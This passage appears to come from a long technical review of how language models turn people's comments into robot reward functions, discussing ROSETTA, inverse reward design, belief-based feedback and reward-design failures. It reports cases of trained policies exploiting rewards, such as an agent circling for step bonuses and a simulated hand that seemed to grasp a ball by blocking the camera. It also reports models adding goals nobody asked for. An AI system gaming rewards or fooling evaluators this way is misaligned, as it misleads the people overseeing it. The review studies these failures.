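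Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, go further and infer preferences from a person's choice of words. In their example, a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. Because the customer named the airline and didn't say "the expensive flight", the wording suggests that the airline mattered. The customer may still prefer cheap flights, other things equal. A booking system that looked only at the chosen flight might instead conclude that the customer likes expensive ones.

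In their model, the listener works backwards from the words $u$ to the customer's feature weights $\theta$, given the available flights $\mathcal{M}$:

$$p(\theta \mid u, \mathcal{M}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid \theta, \mathcal{M})\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal{M})$$

$$p_{\text{speaker}} = (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}$$

The term $p_{\text{action}}$ is the probability that a customer with weights $\theta$ would choose these words to get the right flight booked now, and $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the probability that they would choose them to describe their preferences in general. The balance between the two is set by $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in Lin and colleagues' work.

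To test the model, they paired up online workers for a booking game. One player received secret weights for eight features of a flight and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The other player had to book it. The models then read the descriptions, inferred the weights, and chose from 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The results were:

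- 52.8% correct when the model used only the flight that the words referred to
- 57.8% when it used only what the words suggested about preferences in general
- 59.1% when it used both

For comparison, a model that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others scored 60.2%.

These results support paying attention to how people phrase things much more strongly than they support filling in what people leave out. Lin and colleagues drew the weights at random, so players had nothing obvious to omit, and they leave realistic expectations (such as that most people prefer cheaper flights) to future work. The chosen flight carries information about features the player didn't mention, but adding it to the words improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The benefit over words alone was clearest after five or more descriptions from the same player, whereas people in the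 ROSETTA experiments gave at most four comments in a row. The model also chose only among weights for eight known features and could not add new features.

Even with a fixed list of features, the model couldn't always infer how general a remark was. If someone says they like "the cheap jetblue flight", they may like JetBlue, or they may just be identifying the flight. Comments to robots have the same ambiguity. "Be gentler with the red one" could be about red objects in general or about the one object that happens to be fragile.

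The model outputs a probability distribution, which in the JetBlue example leaves the customer's view on price uncertain. Reward code usually turns such a guess into a fixed weight, which discards the uncertainty. So even if a translator is right to suspect an unspoken preference, that doesn't justify giving it a fixed weight in the reward.

### The lava problem

A second argument for inference is that a literal reward can fail badly in a situation its author didn't foresee. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests her reward on terrain with grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward doesn't account for lava, so the robot drives straight through it.

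They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really has in mind, and $\tilde M$ the environment she was thinking of. The robot assumes that she chose weights that produce good behaviour in that environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

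Here $\xi$ is a path the robot might take under the written weights, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that path, and $\beta$ is how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards. Turning this around with Bayes' rule gives the probability that her real weights are $w$:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The vector $\tilde\phi$ holds the average features of the paths that her reward produces in $\tilde M$, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. None of those paths crosses lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the weight on lava drops out of the fraction. The written reward therefore leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged. A cautious planner will avoid lava, because some of the plausible weights make it very bad. In simulated grid worlds, robots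 that reasoned this way did substantially better than robots that took the written reward literally.

The same reasoning applies to comments. If someone says "faster is fine" after watching a robot work at an empty table, the comment is poor evidence about how fast the robot should move near a glass.

But the formula never concludes that lava is bad. It concludes that the engineer's reward is uninformative about lava, and the separate decision to plan cautiously does the rest. If the unfamiliar terrain were a perfectly good shortcut, the robot would avoid that too. The argument therefore supports doubt about features that didn't vary in what the person saw. A translator who adds a term for some imagined purpose does the opposite, because it replaces doubt with a definite preference. (One could object that avoiding the unfamiliar is itself a goal nobody stated. That's true, but a designer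 can state it once, openly, and it doesn't depend on guessing what a particular person meant by a particular remark.)

### The argument for restraint

The main argument for restraint is that people can correct an omission they see more easily than a goal they don't know about. If the translator ignores "way too fast", the person will see a fast robot in the next video and can repeat the complaint. But if it adds a preference for staying away from the table's edge, the only visible sign is a ball taking a slightly odd path, which the person may put down to clumsiness or not notice. The added term may then remain in every later reward.

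People seem to notice omissions. Without the interpretation step, ROSETTA's later modules often ignored an unclear comment and returned the old reward. Srivastava and colleagues report that the robots still learned these rewards very well, so the success rate was high. But satisfaction fell because people could see the robot wasn't doing what they had asked.

However, the argument covers only omissions that show up in the video. A missing rule about lava is as hard to notice as an unwanted rule about the table's edge until the robot encounters lava. The argument also assumes that the person gets another chance, as they do in a simulator. A real robot carrying something hot may cause serious harm with its first mistake.

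A translator can also remove much of the asymmetry by telling the person what it added. The person can read "I also penalised knocking things over" in a second and easily reject the penalty. This works for one or two additions, but less well for twenty, or for an addition that only an engineer would understand.

The case for restraint is strong for invented goals and fairly weak for common norms. An invented goal is likely to be wrong, and the person is unlikely to spot it. A norm such as not breaking things is probably right, and leaving it out can cause harm. But an engineer can write a norm that holds for almost everyone into the base reward once, where others can inspect it, so the translator doesn't need to infer it from each comment. If a preference is plausible for this person but not for everyone, the robot could ask instead of guessing.

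### When the person is wrong about what happened

Both sides so far assume that the person saw what the robot did. In a 2017 experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it. People approved, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the person believed had happened. They separate two quantities:

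$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

$G(\xi)$ is how good the robot's behaviour $\xi$ really is by the person's own standards, and $G_O(o)$ is the feedback they give after seeing the video $o$. Both depend on $R_\omega$, how much the person likes feature $\omega$, but $G$ uses $\lambda_\omega$, how far the feature was really present, while $G_O$ uses $\epsilon_\omega$, how far the person believed it was. In the robot hand example, the person wrongly believed the hand had grasped the ball, so the feature "ball grasped" has $\lambda = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$. A learner that relies on $\lambda$ has to attribute the praise to something that really happened, such as the hand being between the camera and the ball, whereas a learner that is given $\epsilon$ can attribute it to grasping.

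If the person's beliefs across the videos cover every combination of features that can occur, the feedback completely determines their values. If they always believe that a nearby hand is a grasping hand, the feedback may not fully determine their values, because they always think of the two features as occurring together. The work is theoretical, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly. They suggest using large pretrained models to approximate those beliefs, but have not tested this.

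Comments make the problem easier than simple approval, because they often state what the person believes the robot did. If someone says "nice grip on the ball", the translator can check in the simulator whether the robot was gripping it. If it wasn't, the translator should reward gripping, which the person praised, rather than the movement in the video. It should also tell the person about the mistake, since their next comment may build on it. ROSETTA's prompts don't allow for this, because they tell the model that a person will never refer to something that isn't in the video. That rule is sensible when someone calls a cube a "block", but not when they praise a grasp that never happened.

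A comment can rest on a false belief that its wording doesn't show. If the video of the robot plays at double speed and the person says "way too fast", a translator can write a speed cap that matches the comment exactly, and the robot will still end up slower than the person wanted. Comparing the code with the comment would not reveal the error.

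## How does a translator work that is told not to speculate?

Srivastava and colleagues presented ROSETTA at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They built it for people who talk to a robot without thinking about rewards and may want something quite different after each video. The system first interprets the comment, then plans a reward and writes the code. The ban on speculation applies only to the planning step. Whether the ban keeps unstated goals out of the reward depends on what the planner receives and what happens to the plan afterwards.

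### From the video to an instruction

ROSETTA first turns the video into text. When the policy controls the arm moment by moment, the software takes every fifth frame. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives each frame with the coordinates of the objects and writes a caption. It then compares neighbouring captions and describes what the robot did in between. GPT-4o was weak at judging space and motion, so its instructions for the comparison are to focus on the coordinates, since the captions might be wrong.

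The later steps work from this text and do not receive the images. A twitch that falls between two sampled frames may be missing from the text, even if it is what annoyed the person.

The next module, Preference Grounding, *grounds* the person's comment, which means rewriting it so that words like "it", "the other one" and "further" are replaced with definite objects, places and directions. GPT-4o receives the current task as a single sentence, the text of the video and the person's comment. It returns a summary of what the robot did and the rewritten comment. In response to a second prompt, GPT-4o revises the task sentence if the comment changes the task or adds to it, and leaves the sentence unchanged if the comment is only about how well the robot performed.

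ROSETTA relies heavily on that task sentence to retain earlier feedback. The grounding prompt has no slot for earlier comments, so a request from two rounds ago is kept only if it entered the task sentence or the reward code, which the later modules also receive. "Go slower" could easily count as a remark about performance, in which case it would be kept only in a few lines of code. ROSETTA rewrites that code every round, so the request could be lost, just as the height terms were lost to rewriting in the Eureka experiment.

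The examples that Srivastava and colleagues give of successful exchanges show how much the rewriting can change:

| What the person wanted | The rewritten comment | What the rewriting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Light-coloured items in one bin, dark ones in the other | Apple and orange in one bin, baseball and tennis ball in the other | Decided that an orange counts as dark |
| "Can the robot pick up the other items on the floor?" | Pick up the soup can and put it in the drawer | Supplied the drawer |
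| Push the green cube next to the pink one, then drop the red cube on top | Move the green cube next to the purple one, then place the red cube on top | Corrected "pink", and lost "push" and "drop" |
| More of the ball-pushing, whose use of the claw the person liked, but as far right as possible | Push the ball as far right as possible | Lost the praise for the claw |

The people who made these comments scored the results 87.5 or 100 out of 100, so the changes did no visible harm. Most listeners would have supplied the drawer too, because the robot had just put an apple in it. But the word "push" can matter. For the person who wanted the ball pushed to a spot beside the bin, rewriting "push" as "move" would have dropped the main point of the request.

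### Planning under the ban

The Staging module, which plans the reward, also runs on GPT-4o. It divides the task into stages, each of which rewards the robot for a single outcome. For the comment "nestle the ball into the bin", it planned a stage that rewards putting the ball in the bin's corner, with little room for error.

The model must incorporate the feedback "as given" and add nothing that contradicts it. It must not invent changes of its own or "speculate about what the feedback is going for".

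The same list requires a complete plan that includes every step the robot needs, mentioned or not. This is compatible with the ban on speculation if the ban applies only to what the robot should achieve, and the model is free to work out how. The model could then infer that the arm has to get behind the ball before pushing it, but not that the ball should stay away from the table's edge. This is close to the distinction between a shaping term and an unstated goal, although the prompt doesn't use those terms or include a test for telling the two apart.

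Even a model that follows the rules has to interpret the feedback. The word "nestle" does not specify a corner, so one of the modules must have added that detail. The addition was reasonable, but the ban on speculation gives no way to distinguish a reasonable interpretation from speculation.

Two further rules protect the training and have nothing to do with the comment. The planner must never ask the robot to let go of an object, and must never have it hover over a spot before lowering something there. Srivastava and colleagues added the first because letting go is hard to learn when holding on usually pays better. But if the person asks the robot to release the ball, the planner can't obey both this rule and the one about taking feedback as given. (The researchers asked people to avoid such requests. At least one person made one anyway.)

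In tasks that use ready-made movements, the planner can choose only from picking up, placing and pushing, and it should use as few stages as possible. Like the template method of Yu and colleagues, this leaves little room for invention or for comments about anything except where things go.

### When part of a comment is impossible

A commenter can ask for something the robot or the software cannot do. The robot can't pick up a ball much wider than its gripper. The software lets the models edit only the reward and the success condition, so they can't move a fixed bin or change the robot's starting position. In either case the model must write "I cannot do", name the part it can't do, and implement only the rest.

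This rule prevents a common way of adding unstated goals. If the robot can't lift the big ball, a model trying to help might reward pushing it instead. Pushing may be a fine substitute, but the person hasn't chosen it and might prefer that the robot leave the ball alone.

The rule can still produce behavior nobody asked for when the parts of a request depend on each other. Suppose someone asks the robot to move the bin aside and then roll the ball straight across the table. A translator that drops the first half and keeps the second will train the robot to roll the ball into the bin.

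The procedure also has no clear way to pass the "I cannot do" line on to the person. People in the experiments received videos and filled in a form stating that the researchers had tried to incorporate their feedback. Someone who sees only that the bin hasn't moved can't tell whether the system refused the request or misunderstood it, and may well repeat it. Passing the line on would take almost no extra work.

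Whether the rule applies can depend on what the person's words refer to. The request "can it start further back?" is impossible if "it" means the robot, but a reward term can handle the request if the person meant the point where the arm begins its push. The planner receives only the interpretation kept in the rewritten request. Physically impossible requests were rare in the data, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the rule works.

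### Writing and checking the code

A different OpenAI model, o1-mini, turns the plan into code. It works with a checklist of engineering advice, which settles several things that the comments don't specify. Each stage's reward should have the same maximum and switch on only when that stage's prerequisites are met, and the success bonus should be about a quarter of everything else combined. For the tasks with ready-made movements, a fixed template sets the weights, and the model only fills in target positions, distances and success tests.

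With weights set by convention, the model doesn't have to guess how much the person cares about each thing. But the weights stay the same even when the person cares a great deal about one of them.

The simulator then runs the code, and the model repairs any errors. Next, the model reviews its work in a series of follow-up checks, each looking for particular mistakes. The checks for moment-by-moment control cover geometry, target positions, the shape of rewards and penalties, and the timing of the stages. The instruction behind the speed limit in the first example comes from one of these checks. Each check can produce a new version of the reward. ROSETTA writes seven versions per comment and trains three, according to the researchers' cost estimate. The person watches a video from each trained version and picks a favourite, which becomes the starting point for the next comment. Training takes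 the most resources, with a single reward for the task with a ball and two bins requiring 100 million simulated steps.

Srivastava and colleagues say they repeat the engineering advice as checks because a model can lose information in a long prompt. By the same reasoning, the ban on speculation should need repeating too, but it appears only in the planning prompts. The follow-up checks don't test whether the code contains something the person didn't request.

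One of them even has the opposite effect. It requires every target to be a specific point with all three coordinates, because a robot with no constraint along some direction may fly off or crash. In the banana example, the grounding step leaves three shelves as options, but the coding model needs a point, so it will probably pick one. This is usually harmless, but it causes problems when the robot needed that freedom to satisfy another part of the request, as with the ball beside the bin.

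### A guess that arrives as an order

The grounding prompt instructs the first module to rewrite the comment so that it directs the robot to do exactly what the person "meant" to ask for, which requires inferring intent. The planner is forbidden to speculate about intent, but it receives this rewrite in place of the original comment, labeled as the human's feedback. If the first module guesses that the soup can belongs in the drawer, the planner receives that guess as something the person said and acts on it without speculating itself.

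The prompt's wording makes this worse by requiring the model to phrase its rewrite as a directive, so tentative suggestions and firm demands look alike. The rewrite must also be unambiguous, and the prompt gives the model no way to report that two readings are equally likely.

The exchange about spinning the ball shows the effect. After the first comment, ROSETTA correctly changed its task sentence from pushing the ball to the goal to pushing it as far right as possible. In the second comment, the person asked for a spinning motion, and the rewritten comment added nothing to that request. But the new task sentence was to push the ball "to goal position" with a spinning motion. The goal position did not appear in the comment, the rewrite or the previous task sentence. Perhaps the model took it from the scene description, which still included the target on the table.

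From then on the goal was part of the official task, which is probably why ROSETTA kept it when interpreting the third comment. The goal had been in the original task, but the first comment displaced it and the system then put it back. A planner that followed all its rules would have rewarded the goal.

Some part of the system has to interpret the comment, and there is a good case for doing most of that in one place and in plain English, because almost anyone can check the sentence "put the soup can in the drawer" and very few people can check the code generated from it. ROSETTA makes little use of this advantage because it doesn't require the person to approve the sentence. A modest improvement would be to give the planner the original comment as well, and to have the grounding module mark which parts of its rewrite the person said and which it inferred. The ban on speculation could then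 be applied to the inferred parts.

The grounding prompt warns the model not to assume that a person who lists several requests wants them in that order, and not to treat praise for the last attempt as a request for the next one. These warnings are useful against those particular mistakes, but they don't limit how far the model may go in working out what someone meant.

### How people judged the results

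Srivastava and colleagues tested the system with five people hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each person watched a video of a simulated robot arm lasting a few seconds, commented on it, waited for the robot to train, judged the result, and then repeated the process. The same person made every comment in a series, so the system had to follow an individual's changing wishes.

The 116 comments formed 35 chains. Twenty chains of four comments came from two environments in which the policy controls the arm moment by moment, one with a ball and a target and one with a ball and two bins. The other 15 chains were shorter and came from three environments in which the arm uses ready-made movements to handle cubes, put fruit and balls into bins, or fill a drawer.

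People could word their feedback freely but were restricted in what they could ask for, so the results are much more about free wording than free choice of goals. They were told to leave speed alone, avoid asking for several goals at once, and tolerate some jitter. They were also told not to refer to what happened earlier in a run, because the reward has almost no access to it. When someone asked the gripper to pause above a ball and then continue down, the most successful robots paused and never moved again. With the ready-made movements, people could comment only on positions.

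The main results are 86% human satisfaction and an 87% success rate. The satisfaction figure is the share of comments, about 100 of the 116, after which the person was more satisfied with the new video than with the previous one. The average satisfaction rating was 79 on a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is complete satisfaction.

The success rate also needs caution, because it measures how often the robot meets the success condition that ROSETTA wrote. A robot that perfectly learns the wrong goal therefore counts as a success. The success rate is also for the most successful of the trained versions, while the satisfaction figure is for the version the person chose. These were the same version only 66% of the time, so a system that selected by success rate would often have chosen a different version from the person.

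The people were happier with the ready-made movements (an average score of 92, compared with 76 for moment-by-moment control), even though the robots succeeded slightly less often with them (82% compared with 89%). Ready-made movements may simply look more competent, and comments about positions are easier to satisfy than comments about manner.

The figures for each step in a chain are:

| Comment | Success rate | More satisfied than before | Satisfaction score |
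|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 90.0% | 90.0 |
| Second | 89.4% | 80.0% | 75.6 |
| Third | 94.4% | 80.0% | 76.9 |
| Fourth | 78.1% | 89.5% | 78.9 |

The success rates and the shares of more satisfied people average to the totals for moment-by-moment control, so the table probably covers only those 20 chains. In that case, each row is based on about 20 comments. The rise from 80% to 89.5% amounts to one extra satisfied person, and the fall in success at the fourth comment could come from three or four failed policies. The table does support the claim that the system kept working as requests accumulated. The clearest change is the drop in the satisfaction score after the first comment, the only one that ROSETTA interpreted without earlier rewrites of its own to build on.

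Srivastava and colleagues also tried four chains of two comments on a real arm that handles three cubes. The comments were requests for arrangements such as a new stacking order, or a line of cubes instead of a stack. The policies had trained only in simulation, and the FoundationPose vision system estimated the cubes' positions from a single camera. The robot succeeded 72.5% of the time after the first comment and 80% after the second. The researchers saw no loss in moving from simulation to the real robot, provided that the vision system reported the right positions. With only eight comments, all about where to put cubes, the test is mainly evidence that the trained movements carry over to a real robot. It adds little about interpretation, because that happens before the robot is involved.

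### The comparison with Eureka and Text2Reward

Srivastava and colleagues report 33% higher human satisfaction with ROSETTA than with Eureka and Text2Reward. They made this comparison and tested ROSETTA's modules on 30 additional comments that they describe as difficult, so the advantage might be smaller on an ordinary mix of comments.

The older systems were tested outside the conditions they were designed for. Xie and colleagues built Text2Reward to start from a clearly stated goal, such as pushing a chair to a marked position. Here Text2Reward and Eureka each had one round instead of several, and the person's choice among the videos replaced a fitness score. This is a fair test of whether a method can respond immediately to a new wish, but it meant Eureka could not use its search.

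Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that methods like Eureka typically rely on coarse signals such as success rates. When the person has just changed the task, the old success rate is also misleading, because it measures success at the previous task.

The comparison of success rates is even less informative. In the experiment, Eureka and Text2Reward could rewrite the reward but not the separate function that defines success. If the person later asked for the ball somewhere other than the target, a robot that put it there would still fail the test. The satisfaction scores are the better comparison because the person judges the video, regardless of which function the model could edit.

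The advantage disappears on corrective comments, where the person only wants the existing task done better, and the older systems did at least as well. This makes sense, because those systems can't change the success condition, even by mistake, and the ability to find a new goal doesn't help when the comment contains none. A cautious designer might therefore first check whether a comment changes the task, and let the model edit the success condition only if it does. ROSETTA makes a similar check when it updates the task sentence, but the coding model can edit the success condition either way.

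### What the ban itself contributes

The researchers tested three reduced versions of ROSETTA, each missing one part:

- **No grounding.** The planner received the person's own words. For context-dependent comments, the share of people who were more satisfied than before fell from 84.6% to 70%. The samples were probably small, since 84.6% is, for example, 11 out of 13. On corrective comments this version did as well as the full system.
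- **No staging.** The coding model received the grounded comment without a plan. Satisfaction scores were 22.2% worse overall.
- **No follow-up checks.** This version matched the full system only on corrective comments, where Srivastava and colleagues think the checks distract the model.

Of the versions tested, the one without grounding comes closest to a strict reading of comments, because the ban on speculation applied to the person's actual words. A model that can't tell what a comment means and may not speculate can do little safely except return the old reward. The ban may therefore have contributed to this failure, although the researchers attribute it to the unclear wording. Either way, the ban seems workable for the planner only because another module has already guessed what the comment means.

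No test removes only the ban on speculation. The version without staging removes the ban, which is in the planning prompt, but also removes the plan and all the other planning rules. Any of these changes could have caused the drop in satisfaction, and the lack of a plan is the most obvious explanation.

The comparison with the older systems doesn't isolate the effect of the ban on speculation either. The prompts that Srivastava and colleagues wrote for Eureka and Text2Reward also include an instruction to incorporate human feedback "as given". They lack the explicit ban on speculation, but they also lack the grounding, staging and follow-up checks, and they don't allow changes to the success condition. Any of these differences could account for ROSETTA's advantage.

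ROSETTA is good evidence that a language model can turn loosely worded comments into behaviour people like, but almost no evidence that telling the model not to speculate helps. The instruction might prevent many unstated goals, or the model might have behaved the same without it. ROSETTA also used GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are long superseded. Newer models should need much less help with geometry and code, but it isn't obvious whether they would add more unstated goals or fewer.

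A fairly simple experiment could settle whether the sentence telling the model not to speculate has an effect. Researchers would run the same comments through the prompts with and without that sentence. People who don't know which version they are reading would then count the reward terms that nothing in the comment, its context or the task supports. The experiment wouldn't require training a robot, because the question is about what the model writes.

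## How do unstated goals get into the reward in practice?

Until someone runs that count, the evidence is mostly individual cases in which a published prompt, a piece of code or the person's next comment shows where an addition came from. Some cases start from a task description instead of a comment, but they still show what a model or an engineer adds without being asked.

### Two guesses about what a person meant

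In the ROSETTA experiments, the person who wanted the ball to spin scored the four results in the series 87.5, 75, 50 and 100. The lowest score, 50, followed the third comment, in which the person said that the robot had "rolled the ball in a big circle" and suggested that it "just rotate the ball".

ROSETTA's grounding step kept the old goal, which was back in the task sentence by then. It also misread the remark about the circle. The rewritten comment asked for a more direct route, as if the circle were a poor way to reach the goal. But the person probably mentioned the circle because the ball was travelling at all, since "just rotate" suggests they wanted only rotation. The two mistakes reinforce each other, because a circle is a bad path only if the ball has to get somewhere.

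Srivastava and colleagues print a shortened version of this comment in their opening figure, next to an excerpt of reward code:

```python
spin_r = tanh(angvel) * tanh(xvel * 5.0)
rew += spin_r * in_stg2
```

Judging by the variable names, the first factor depends on how fast the ball spins and the second on how fast it travels along one axis. The code multiplies them, so this term adds no reward when the ball spins on the spot. If the excerpt comes from the same round, the term did not reward what the person had suggested. In the next video, the robot pushed the ball to the right of the target while turning it sideways.

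The person had to use the fourth comment to cancel the goal. Four comments took two to four days, so the wrong guess delayed them by up to a day.

ROSETTA made a similar guess when a person asked whether the robot could pick up the other items on the floor. Lifting the soup can would have satisfied the literal request, but ROSETTA had the robot put it in the drawer with the apple. The robot succeeded every time, and the person gave a score of 100.

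In both cases the model applied the old task's purpose to a new request, but the soup-can guess had much more evidence to support it. The scene contained one container, the apple was already in it, and the person was complaining about an unfinished job. Someone who calls a job unfinished presumably wants more of the same, while someone who says "just" is more likely to be narrowing the task. A translator could use that difference, although two examples are weak support for a rule, and the researchers picked both from exchanges they considered successful.

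### A worked example that does too much

Prompts often include a sample exchange for the model to imitate. The appendix to the ROSETTA paper has one in a prompt for LMPC (short for language model predictive control), a 2024 method for learning from human feedback. In the sample, a person remarks that the robot moves toward the object but doesn't try to grasp it. The reward changes as follows:

$$r_{\text{before}} = -0.1\,d \qquad\qquad r_{\text{after}} = -0.2\,d + g + 0.05\,h$$

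Here $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the object, $g$ is 1 while the robot grasps the object and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is how long it has held the object.

Only $g$ addresses the comment. The sample answer also doubles the weight on distance, with a note that this is for a faster approach, which the person hadn't asked for. That change is probably harmless. The bonus for holding on is more of a problem. It is labeled small in the code, but it grows for as long as the robot keeps its grip. If $h$ counts steps, the total reward from the bonus matches the total from $g$ after 39 steps and exceeds it from then on. A robot trained this way has a strong incentive never to put the object down.

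The sample answer also doesn't match its task, which is to pull a cube onto a target. According to a note in the environment's code, the gripper should pull from behind the cube, not grip it, but the answer rewards gripping and has no term for getting the cube to the target.

This exchange could lead a model to respond to a complaint by fixing it and then improving a few other things. None of the ROSETTA tests varied the sample, so it is unknown whether models do pick up that habit. Prompt writers can easily guard against it by choosing a sample answer that changes only what the comment mentions.

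### Old code

ROSETTA's prompts include the previous reward function, which helps the model connect ordinary words to the names in the code. Srivastava and colleagues call the side effect a key failure of this approach: mistakes from earlier rounds contaminate later ones. They list it as one of two frequent reasons why results got somewhat worse over a series of comments. (The other was people insisting on something difficult.)

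In their clearest example, the robot had to pick up an apple about 5 centimetres tall. The model set the gripper's target 10 centimetres above the apple's centre, well above its top. The robot still learned the task, thanks to a correct success condition and some luck. In the next round, the model rewrote the line but kept the 10 centimetres and the note explaining them. This time the robot kept reaching for the apple without going low enough. Its success rate and the person's satisfaction were both 0.

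The offset remained after a follow-up check designed to catch this mistake, in which the model has to confirm that it put the target at the centre of the object. The earlier success may also have hidden the problem, because a person who watched the first video had nothing to complain about.

Strictly speaking, the offset was a bad shaping term, not an unstated goal. ROSETTA's template for these tasks gives up to 5 points for choosing the target position and 10 for completing the stage, so picking up the apple still scored higher than reaching above it, but the robot never learned to do it. A real unstated goal can persist in the same way, as the energy penalty did through all five of Eureka's programs for the running humanoid.

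Inheritance can also preserve a goal the person has just cancelled. When a comment has unusual phrasing, ROSETTA sometimes returns the old reward almost unchanged, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as a common failure. This does little damage if the comment was a correction, but if the person wanted something else, the robot may very competently pursue an old goal that nobody wants anymore.

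*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compares six published methods, including Eureka, on four sets of simulated tasks. Its results suggest that old reward terms are generally hard to remove. Extra rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights without changing the structure much. If so, a questionable term in the first program has a good chance of remaining in the last one. These methods revised rewards using scores or a model's judgement of the video. A comment that changes the task should cause bigger rewrites, but ROSETTA's barely edited rewards show that it doesn't always.

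### Rules that the designers wrote in advance

A standing rule applies to every comment, including comments its author didn't foresee. One person's series of comments ran straight into the ROSETTA planner's ban on asking the robot to let go of an object:

1. The person wanted the robot to release the ball after placing it. In the next video, the robot lifted the ball above the bin and held on.
2. The person asked for the ball in the corner of the bin. The robot again held it above the bin.
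3. The person wrote that the robot should stop bringing the ball above the corner and then releasing it, since that didn't seem to be working. It should put the ball "straight down into the bin corner". The robot then moved the ball to the corner.

The researchers present the last step as evidence that the system can recover from a confused history, but it recovered only after the person had given up on the original request. The person had tried to work out what was wrong from the videos and changed what they wanted to suit the robot. The researchers had asked participants to avoid requests to let go, but a video of a robot holding on doesn't show that the planner has a rule against letting go.

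The rule may not be the whole explanation. The researchers classify the first request as one that their reward format can't handle, because the robot has to complete several steps in order. They also report that robots learned to let go in many other cases, mostly by doing it by chance and receiving the success bonus. So this series shows the conflict between a rule and a comment more clearly than it shows the rule's effect.

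Fixed weights can have a similar effect. They contributed to the failure with the ball beside the bin, where the person wanted a push but the most successful robots picked the ball up. The reward penalized opening the gripper, but ROSETTA sets its success bonus by convention, and here the bonus outweighed the penalty. Srivastava and colleagues note that the comment didn't make clear that pushing mattered more than the exact position, and the conventional bonus wrongly gave position priority.

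### What models assume about a task

The walking reward from *Residual Reward Models* shows how a model can turn a minimum into a target. The researchers gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the source code of the simulator with the existing reward removed. They added that the robot "is required to walk normally" and asked for a reward. GPT-5 returned

$$r = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v-1}{0.25}\right)^2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{u+1}{2} + 0.5\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z-1.2}{0.2}\right)^2}$$

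where $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, $u$ is how upright the torso is (from −1 to 1) and $z$ is its height in metres. The numbers 1 and 1.2 appear in the source code as constants for walking speed and standing height. In the task's own reward both are minimums, and the robot loses nothing by exceeding them. GPT-5 put each at the centre of a bell curve, so that the reward falls on both sides.

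For a robot that is upright and at the right height, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Speed (m/s) | GPT-5's reward, as a share of its maximum | The task's own reward, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

Under GPT-5's reward, walking at 2 metres per second earns no more than standing still. Standing still also earns half the maximum, because GPT-5 added the terms where the task multiplies them. The first term barely changes at low speeds, so a robot that has just begun to move gets little extra reward for going faster. The researchers blame these features for slow learning on the walking tasks. But on robot-arm tasks, GPT-5's rewards were the best of the three kinds of starting reward they tried.

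One could defend the speed penalty, since the request was for normal walking and someone who wants a walk may well object to a run. The height penalty is harder to support. In both cases, the constants in the code seem to have mattered more than the request. The template-based reward for the running humanoid had the same flaw.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* documents a cruder mistake, which the researchers call reward flooding. An agent in a small grid world had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, added 0.02 points to the reward for every step forward, presumably to encourage exploration. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 point, and fifty steps in any direction earn as much. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. As with the bicycle that rode around its starting point, a small reward for something useful became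 the main goal because the agent could collect it repeatedly.

The researchers repeatedly found flooding in the generated rewards, along with misunderstandings of the simulator, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. They no longer found these misunderstandings once the prompt fully described the simulator. Chance differences in what the model wrote accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on this task (plausible range 66% to 100%). Two people who give the same model the same request may therefore get rewards with quite different extra goals. In another grid world, where the agent has to get past lava, the agent succeeded 38% of the time with the model's first reward and 64% with no added terms.

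Strange behaviour doesn't prove that someone added a goal. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of robots trained on generated rewards. On a benchmark of humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In a simulation of care work, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The reward very probably had no term that encouraged that force. The task description didn't specify how hard to press, so training determined the force. A person watching the video can't tell an extra goal from a missing one, and may respond to a missing force limit by asking for a change somewhere else.

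### Human designers

Engineers make comparable mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

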